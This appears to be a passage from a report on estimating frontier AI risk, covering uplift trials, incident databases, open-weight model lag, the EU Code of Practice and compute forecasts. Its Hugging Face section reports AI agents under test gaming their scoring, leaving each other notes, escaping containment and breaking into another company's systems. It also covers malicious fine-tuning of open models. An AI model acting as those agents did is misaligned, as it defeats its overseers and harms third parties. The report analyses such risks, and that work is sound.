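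For a pathway in which a beginner tries to make a pathogen, this result supports a modest multiplier on the laboratory step. It makes a tenfold effect from mid-2025 models very unlikely, at least for beginners doing tasks like these. It doesn't show that the models were useless, because when the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of participants with models than without reached the step in 21 cases. The trial was also too small for its main question. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

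The control group also gives a useful baseline. About 7% of beginners finished the core tasks without AI, in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. In a companion survey, subject experts and forecasters with strong records had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. Both predictions were too high, and so was the improvement they implied from using models. Most current risk models depend on expert estimates of this sort, but unfortunately there are few trials to check them against.

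A modeller could still misuse the numbers by applying the ratio for a typical task, 1.42, once per step. For a pathway with three laboratory tasks, this gives 1.42 cubed, or almost 2.9. The statistical model's estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, and 2.9 lies above the top of its interval. The ratio can't simply be multiplied this way because it is an average over tasks that differ a lot, and the same people tend to do well or badly at several of them.

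The trial also shows how badly selective citation can mislead, even with a single paper. Someone could argue that AI is dangerous by citing the cell culture results for participants who attended nearly every session (80% succeeded with models and 63% without), or that it is harmless by citing the main result (5.2% with models and 6.6% without). Both comparisons are correct, but a reviewer who had chosen the outcome measure in advance would have used the main result and reported the others as secondary.

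The trial didn't cover other steps of the pathway, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants did the tasks as separate exercises, some of them simplified. A real attacker might also have more training, or more than four hours a day to work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### How old the evidence is when it appears

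Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models available on the trial's first day, in May 2025. The trial began about five weeks later, on 26 June, and ended on 22 August. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, about nine months after the model's release and 180 days after the last laboratory session.

Participants got GPT-5 with 15 days left and Claude Opus 4.1 with only four, so they did most of their work with older models. By the time the paper came out, its bibliography already included the developers' documentation for three newer models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

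One trial can't establish the usual delay for the field, and a study in which people answer questions at a computer takes much less time than one in which they grow cells. But physical experiments matter most for this step, and they have a minimum length. A review adds further delay because it leaves out anything published after its last search. If that search ended six months ago and the newest study in the review took nine months to appear, a developer reading it now has evidence about models that are at least 15 months old.

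An old result is a lower bound on how much newer models help only if the reviewer compares like with like, for instance both models without filters. Newer models could plausibly help more, because they may make fewer of the errors that held participants back in DNA assembly, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Users may also get better at asking. But the participants never ran into a safety filter, and a beginner using a commercial product in 2026 may well do so. Even a like-for-like comparison doesn't show how much more the newer model helps. The ratio of 1.42 was measured for a group of beginners using a set of models from mid-2025, and the trial can't show whether the ratio for a later model is 1.5 or 5.

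A developer can shorten the delay by including preprints and repeating the search before each major release. It could also rerun the same protocol with a newer model, which would save much of the design work but not the eight weeks.

### Findings that never appear in print

In most sciences, striking results are more likely to be published than dull ones, so reviewers expect published effects to be too large. Research on dangerous capabilities also faces pressures in the other direction. Developers have a commercial reason to publish reassuring results, and a researcher who finds that a model gives real help with a weapon has a good reason not to publish the finding. A reassuring literature could therefore mean that the models are harmless or that the worst findings are confidential, and a reviewer can't tell which by counting papers.

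The laboratory trial went through this kind of filter when an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing it and then authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance, so there is little reason to suspect the result. Still, the board would have faced a much harder decision if the trial had found a tenfold effect.

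Developers' own research needs more caution, including some published under an outsider's name. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. They also find that companies often test too little for how much a model improves what people can do, which is what the trial measured.

The Code addresses part of the problem. According to the text in *AI Act Documents*, a signatory can't use the disclosure rules for independent external evaluators to delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless disclosure would materially increase the risk. The exception is sensible, but it covers the findings that a pathway analyst most needs.

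A reviewer can at least record who funded each study and who could have blocked it, and check whether the estimate changes without developer-controlled studies. Only a developer can add its own unpublished findings.

### Incident databases and near misses

Incident databases record events whether or not researchers had thought to study them. The best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. An entry typically describes the event, the system involved and the people harmed, with links to news coverage. Ziosi and colleagues note that many such databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that got the most attention rather than the most likely or the most severe.

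An incident database doesn't record how many times nothing went wrong, so its count alone can't be used to calculate a rate. Suppose that in one year people run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools, a million times. One run in 10,000 causes damage, and a tenth of those cases are reported, so the database gains 10 entries. The next year there are five million runs, one in 20,000 causes damage, and a fifth of those cases are reported. The database gains 50 entries, five times as many as the year before, although each run is half as likely to cause damage.

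An analyst cannot calculate the success rates used in the expected-harm formula from incident entries without knowing both the number of runs and the share of incidents that get reported. Outsiders usually know neither, though developers know at least the number of runs on their own systems.

Near misses could help because there are more of them than serious incidents. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If an agent escapes its test environment ten times and causes harm once, a database of harms has one entry, and an analyst who sees only that entry can't tell that escape, the first part of the pathway, is common. Near misses also show which safeguard prevented the harm, or whether it was luck.

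Signatories must take near misses into account when they identify risks, and their reports on serious incidents must cover any related patterns they find in monitoring. The reports must also include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, so each one in effect describes a pathway. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days of the signatory learning that its model was involved. The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. The Code doesn't require signatories to publish them, so a rival developer may never see the most useful incident records in Europe.

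### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to measure how well they could attack computer systems. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, shared information without human direction and downloaded private code. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July.

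One case is enough to show that a pathway exists, but it gives almost no idea of how often it occurs. In this case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test before release, so filters added to the finished product could not have prevented the harm. No criminal gang was involved, and nobody asked the agents to attack. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that they were at first trying to get round the test's scoring system. A developer modelling this pathway would count its test runs rather than criminal gangs, and ask how well it isolates and watches those runs.

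The case also shows why a database entry needs a date and later corrections. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called it the first documented case of an autonomous agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems. A month later, Shivam described about 1,200 agents in contact with one another, around 700 of which took part in the attack. A database might count this as one incident or as 700, and neither count would be much use for calculating an incident rate. "First documented" also depends on reporting, since earlier cases may have gone unnoticed, as this one did for about a week.

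There had been near misses. According to Shivam, OpenAI's investigation found that agents had been leaving each other notes during training runs in May and had found a way onto the internet by the end of the month. Nobody outside OpenAI could have put this in a database at the time. If OpenAI had published the findings in June, other developers could have checked their own test environments for the same weakness.

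The account of the agents' cooperation in July has outside support, while the account of the near misses in May comes from the developer. The outside investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt state that they spent six days in total at OpenAI and that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

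Both investigations appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the intrusion ended, which is far quicker than the laboratory trial. Neither can show how often such events occur. METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar events and count them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Dividing that count by the number of training runs would give a first estimate of the frequency.

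It is harder to say whether a good literature review would have found this pathway beforehand, although its parts were already in print. A year earlier, the Code's appendix had listed evasion of human oversight, collusion with other AI models, disregard for legal duties and inadequate infrastructure security among its risk sources. Its glossary also includes AI models among possible insider threats. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues had warned that most tests covered models in isolation and that tests with several interacting agents were underdeveloped.

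But the Code lists these sources separately and doesn't connect them into a chain that starts with a developer's own safety test and ends in another company's systems. It also treats cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks, and describes cyber offence mainly as help for malicious actors. The intrusion was both a cyberattack and a failure of control, so a developer that modelled the two risks separately could easily have missed it. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios would not have helped either, since they all start with human attackers. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators described what had surprised her about the incident.

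Someone may still have described the whole chain before July 2026. To find out, reviewers would have to search only work published before then and agree in advance how closely a description must match the chain to count. Otherwise, because they know what happened, they could mistake general papers about misbehaving agents for predictions of it.

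## What rival and open-weight models show

Developers can also study models that other companies have released to learn what their own model may be able to do and what attackers can already get elsewhere. What attackers can already get determines how much difference the developer's model would make.

### Testing other developers' models

The developer starts by listing models to compare with its own. The list should include models similar in size, training method and release date, and the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each model, the developer collects the system card, in which the maker describes the model and its safety tests, and any independent test results. It then runs the same tests on every model it can access, because scores from different set-ups are hard to compare.

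The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the testers downloaded the model, ran it on their own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out set-up errors. When they tested the capabilities of the American models, they switched off the filters around them, because a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of skill.

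Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's capability lay roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private software test. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
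| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench: attack code for known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

All three models answer more than 90% of the science questions correctly, so the scores barely distinguish them. These scores alone aren't enough to establish that GLM-5.2 has caught up with Opus 4.8.

Small changes in the set-up also affect the scores. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse in mathematics without a special prompt from Z.ai. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in one assessment and 24.4% in a later one, covered in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A developer that compares its own score with a rival's from another report could easily mistake such a difference for a difference in skill.

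### Two inferences from the same results

Rivals' results are most useful to a developer before its own model exists. If several models of similar size can already write working attack code, the developer should expect its next model to do so too, and prepare tests and safeguards. A rival's failure is weaker evidence, since the rival may have trained on different data or the testers may not have tried hard. Under the Code, if developers of similar models connect them to certain tools, a signatory must test its own model with equivalent tools unless it can rule out such use.

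Capabilities carry over from one model to another better than propensities do. Vanschoren (2025) warns in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still have dangerous tendencies. In one test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory after the testers had told it not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. This result gives other developers a reason to run the same test, but it doesn't show how their own models will behave.

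What attackers can do depends on access as well as skill. If a rival offers a powerful model only to vetted customers, its test results are good evidence of what a similar model could do but little evidence of what a criminal gang can get. The gang can download an old open-weight model today, though that model may be a poor guide to the developer's next one. The developer should assume that the gang can remove the open-weight model's safeguards. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building attack code, and users who run a model themselves can remove its refusals anyway.

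Tests of open-weight models can inform even a step that has little to do with the developer's own model. In the blackout pathway, the gang has to break in before the software's maker ships a fix. *Open-weight models*, a page from the AI trends research organisation Epoch AI, summarises an experiment from October 2026. For six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks after the fixes had been published but before users received them, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Control software for power grids may be harder to attack than a browser, but a developer that assumed gangs need weeks to exploit a published fix should still recheck that estimate.

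### How far open-weight models lag behind

The makers of a closed model can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. They lose this control over a capability once someone releases an open-weight model that has it, so how long open-weight models take to match closed ones matters for estimating risk.

Epoch AI estimated that the delay averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In an update covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average of four months. Both estimates use Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

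For each day in the period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. If the open model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch treated it as having caught up. This rule is lenient because the open model could be worse in 95% of them. If Epoch had required a strictly higher score, the 2026 delay would have been six months.

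Epoch also gives two reasons why the true delay may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for public ones. And closed developers do not always release their best models, so the index leaves some of them out.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyberattack capabilities, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched one released five months earlier.

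AISI also ran longer simulated attacks. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps through a company network of about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far in this simulation as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a non-frontier closed model of that age. AISI regards the long simulations as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them, and they have no defenders who respond to an attack. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so their true delay behind closed models may be slightly shorter.

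Several other estimates exist, some of them newer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a 291-task study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research.

| Estimate | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
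| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder, April 2026 | Cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| US government estimate, in The Straits Times, October 2026 | Cyber skill of GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
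| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skill of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows are about the same model but differ by two or three months. Epoch's general index suggests that the delay has grown slightly, while AISI found that it had shrunk for cyberattacks. These findings are compatible because they cover different skills and periods, but neither is a safe basis for predicting the delay in 2027. A developer would do better to assume a delay of about four to seven months for cyber capabilities, and not to apply that range to biology, which these tests don't cover.

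GLM-5.3 can look close to the frontier or far from it, depending on the task. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos for fear of misuse, but about four months after Mythos appeared, attackers could download a model that was almost as capable on this measure. The security company Irregular ran longer attack scenarios, and GLM-5.3 completed three of 13. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set.

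The most likely explanation is that open models lose track more often on long tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reaches this conclusion about Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and attributes the remaining gap mainly to reliability and efficiency, and less to basic cybersecurity knowledge.

Average scores can understate what attackers can do with a model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 between its launch and the planned release of its parameters, and rated it significantly below the best closed models. On "The Last Ones", it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, but finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker who can afford ten attempts may need only one to work, and AISI put the cost of a full run with GLM-5.2 at about $46. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the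 defenders.

The delay can be used directly in a risk estimate. In the invented blackout example, the model's safeguards block half of the attempts, and expected harm is EUR 10 million a year. Once the gangs switch to an equally skilled open-weight model, nothing blocks their attempts and expected harm rises to EUR 20 million a year. Expected harm in the first year is about EUR 16.7 million if that model arrives after four months, and about EUR 14.2 million if it arrives after seven.

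### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer has to consider what other people could turn it into. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, after its researchers had tried to make them as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this "malicious fine-tuning", meaning training a finished model further for a harmful purpose.

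They did this for two kinds of risk. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them with web access, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. For cyberattacks, they trained it to solve hacking-contest puzzles in a programming environment. They then compared the resulting models with open and closed models on OpenAI's tests for severe risks.

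The fine-tuned models did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 suggests that the fine-tuned models stayed below a fixed limit, whatever other companies had released. The comparison with open models concerns what attackers would gain, and it is reassuring only if the risk from the models already available was acceptable. Epoch's index gives some outside support for the second comparison, at least for general capability. It puts the larger gpt-oss model at 140.8 and an open-weight model released eleven days earlier by the Chinese company Alibaba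 at 145.8, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

OpenAI's engineers can probably fine-tune a model better than most criminals, so this was a demanding test. It can't be a true worst case, because fine-tuning methods improve after release and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI also ran the study on its own product. It is still a good design for other developers to copy, because a test of the unmodified model would have missed capabilities an attacker could add.

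### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The comparison with other open models is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to that of existing models and tools. The case for judging releases this way is strong, because a decision should depend on what it changes. If a gang can already download a model that writes good attack code, a second developer won't prevent blackouts by withholding an equally good one. But it will deprive hospitals of a model they could run without sending patient data to another company, and safety researchers of parameters to study.

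Defenders can also benefit from open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Papadatos of SaferAI argues in the same article that this benefit is overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

This argument becomes a problem when developers apply it repeatedly. Suppose five releases each add 10% to the risk that existed just before them. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they raise the risk by about 61% (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61). Expected harm of EUR 10 million a year would rise to EUR 16.1 million, and no developer would have weighed the full EUR 6.1 million increase when deciding whether to release its model.

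This shows that a limit on marginal risk alone can't limit the total risk. The argument about any one release still stands, because the fifth developer adds only about EUR 1.5 million and refusing to release would not undo the first four. One remedy is to report the total against a fixed baseline, such as the harm without AI that SaferAI estimated for its cyber scenarios, and to limit that total as well. A limit of EUR 15 million would allow the first four releases but not the fifth.

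A fixed limit falls hardest on whichever developer comes last, even if an earlier and less careful one used up most of it. It also needs a regulator or an agreement among developers, because a single company can't enforce a total that depends on its rivals.

Developers also have to be honest about what belongs in the baseline, because a capability can exist in a closed model with working safeguards without being available to everyone. A developer that counted Mythos Preview among the tools attackers already had in April 2026 would have understated the effect of releasing an equally capable open-weight model.

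### Developers' policies on rivals' releases

Some developers' safety policies allow them to change their own requirements in response to a rival's behaviour. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The public acknowledgement lets outsiders count the adjustments. But several adjustments could each meet the last condition and still meaningfully increase the risk together, just like the five releases.

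Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a related change. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for such a rule is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and risk may fall very little. Its weakness is that every developer in a close race can use the same argument to justify continuing.

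The rule also makes good competitor analysis much more important. Whether a company has a significant lead depends on which tests it uses, and the estimates for GLM-5.3 show how much the results of reasonable tests can differ. A developer that wants to continue has an incentive to choose the test on which its rivals look closest.

Under the Code, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks stemming from its own model acceptable, with no exception for what rivals have released. The signatory writes its own acceptance criteria, so it could try to include rivals' releases in them, but it would then have to justify to the AI Office why those criteria keep the risk acceptable.

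### Where the Code relies on comparison

If a signatory to the Code shows, under Appendix 2 of the European Commission's final text, that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, it no longer needs independent outside evaluators for that risk, either before release or to study the model afterwards. If this holds for every risk it has identified, it can also skip the regular six-monthly updates to its Model Report.

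The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. There must also be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

- the signatory foresees no materially different scenario for the risk;
- the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin, on short benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk;
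- no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards could materially increase the risk.

The conditions on scenarios, propensities and safeguards partly address Vanschoren's objection that capability scores alone aren't enough to judge how risky a model is.

The signatory also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, including its architecture, propensities and safeguards. Under the Code, a signatory is assumed to have this visibility into its own models, and into any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. A rival's closed model will rarely qualify, since a system card and access to a chatbot provide far too little information. An open-weight model at least comes with its parameters, but its developer may not have published how it trained the model or the results of its safety tests. So signatories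 will probably compare new models mostly with their own older ones.

Signatories must leave a sufficiently wide safety margin where information is missing or scores are uncertain. The margin matters because the appendix also lets them disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk. The appendix doesn't prevent a model that passed this way from becoming the reference for the next one, so a chain of small gains could recreate the rising baseline. Comparing each new model with the oldest reference in the chain would avoid this.

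Commitment 6, on security, has a simpler exemption. Signatories must protect their models against theft and unauthorised access unless a model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose parameters are publicly available. The reasoning is again about marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is publicly available.

Unlike Appendix 2, the commitment names no benchmarks and requires no safety margin. It also doesn't specify how to treat a model that is worse than the open-weight model at most things but better at one. Suppose a company's model is weaker than GLM-5.2 at programming and mathematics but much better at designing viruses. If the two were compared by average score, the company's model might be exempt, even though stealing it would give a thief biological capabilities that GLM-5.2 lacks. The sensible reading is that the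 open-weight model must be better at every capability that matters for a systemic risk.

Even on that reading, the exemption depends on other companies' releases. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, a model at the frontier today could become exempt within a year without any change to the model. A signatory should therefore run its own tests before relaxing its security, because it can't retrieve stolen parameters if the comparison is wrong.

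## Forecasting compute

The gap between closed and open-weight models shows how long rivals took to catch up in the past. To estimate how long they will take in future, forecasters usually start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Over the past decade, models with more training compute have usually been more capable, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown at a fairly steady rate. But several leading developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

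### Estimating training compute from outside

The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in an annex to its guidelines for model providers. One counts operations from the design of the model. For a typical large language model, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four.

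Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This matches the figure in Epoch AI's list of the largest models and is nearly four times the level at which the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only a fraction of them at a time, using the full parameter count gives too high a result.

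The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of the time waiting for data. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can do 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for language models, which would give 3.9 × 10^23. An outsider also has to guess how much of a company's hardware was used to train the model. Epoch AI says media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, so the size of a company's data centres is a poor guide to the size of its training runs.

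When neither method is possible, Epoch AI estimates a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then finds the amount of compute that matches the closed model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks.

The errors vary a lot between these methods. The Commission expects providers, who have the internal records, to be accurate to within 30%. Epoch AI tested its benchmark method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had little more than comments from Anthropic that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and it estimated the compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26, a ninefold range.

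Compute estimates based on benchmarks are also circular if a developer uses them to judge what a rival's model can do. They are derived from the model's test scores and add no information beyond those scores, so the developer should use the scores directly.

The legal total can differ from all of these estimates because it depends on what counts as training. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer generates 100 private training examples with a model and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Evaluations and failed experiments don't count. Neither does training a larger "parent" model that the developer uses to teach a smaller one, so the smaller model's total can leave out much of the compute that contributed to its skill.

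The newest closed models may have no compute estimate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP still ended in mid-2025 and had no entry for GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Some of the older entries, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no number, only a judgement that they are probably above the threshold.

### Fitting a trend and extending it

Forecasters fit a trend by plotting the training compute of the largest models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a tenfold increase. Steady percentage growth then appears as a straight line. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the line for leading language models has risen by 0.7 steps a year since 2020. Because 10^0.7 is about 5, their training compute has grown about fivefold each year, doubling about every five months.

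Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year for this growth rate. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from there, it would reach about 6 × 10^28 FLOP by July 2028. It would reach 3 × 10^28 at four times a year and 11 × 10^28 at six times.

This range is too narrow because it leaves out the possibility that the line will bend. The forecaster also has to choose a starting point. A record-breaking model usually lies above the fitted line, so a forecast that starts from one will tend to be too high.

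### Limits on growth

Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI estimates have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods could finish with a better model. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). All else equal, compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

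The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the largest runs can keep growing fivefold a year only by taking a rising share of the total. There is still some room for this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But if their computing power grew fivefold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, going from 25% to 100% in two years. Epoch AI expects that growth at the top companies could slow once it depends more directly on total chip production.

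Enough hardware already exists to continue the trend in training compute in the short term. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. At 50% utilisation, it could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than four hours and repeat Grok 4's training in about eight days. Extending the trend from Grok 4 gives a largest training run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, which would take Colossus 2 a little over two months.

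Cost is likely to limit compute growth later. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold each year, and that Grok 4 cost around $500 million. After five more years at that rate, a single run would cost about $260 billion in 2030. The industry's total capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year. Power supply could also slow growth. Epoch AI thinks the trends could continue until 2030, but a forecast of fivefold annual growth in compute is much more reliable for 2027 than for 2030.

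### How many models will pass the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. The thresholds are 10^25 FLOP, from the AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, from a US export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

They used 296 models released from 2017 to 2023, taken from Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important. They left out 2024 because models are added to the database some months after release.

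Kumar and Manning started their forecast from the total compute available for AI. Historical data suggested that it would grow by a factor of 6.3 a year, while an earlier analysis of chip production and use suggested 3.4. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they admit is subjective, and arrived at 4.1. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest had used about 90% of training compute, and they assumed this pattern would continue.

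They also had to assume what share of each year's training compute the largest model would use. A share of 50% leaves room for at most two models of that size, while 5% leaves room for at most 20. They varied this share between 5% and 50% and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
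|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the model to data from the same years. For 2024, the simulation produced 23 models above 10^25, close to the actual count of 24, but they had given it the true size of that year's largest model.

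Some of the assumptions are also very uncertain. Kumar and Manning cite another estimate that 90% of AI compute went to training in 2024, more than twice the share they assume. They also expect their medians to be too low, particularly for thresholds far below the largest models of the day, because the database leaves out less notable models.

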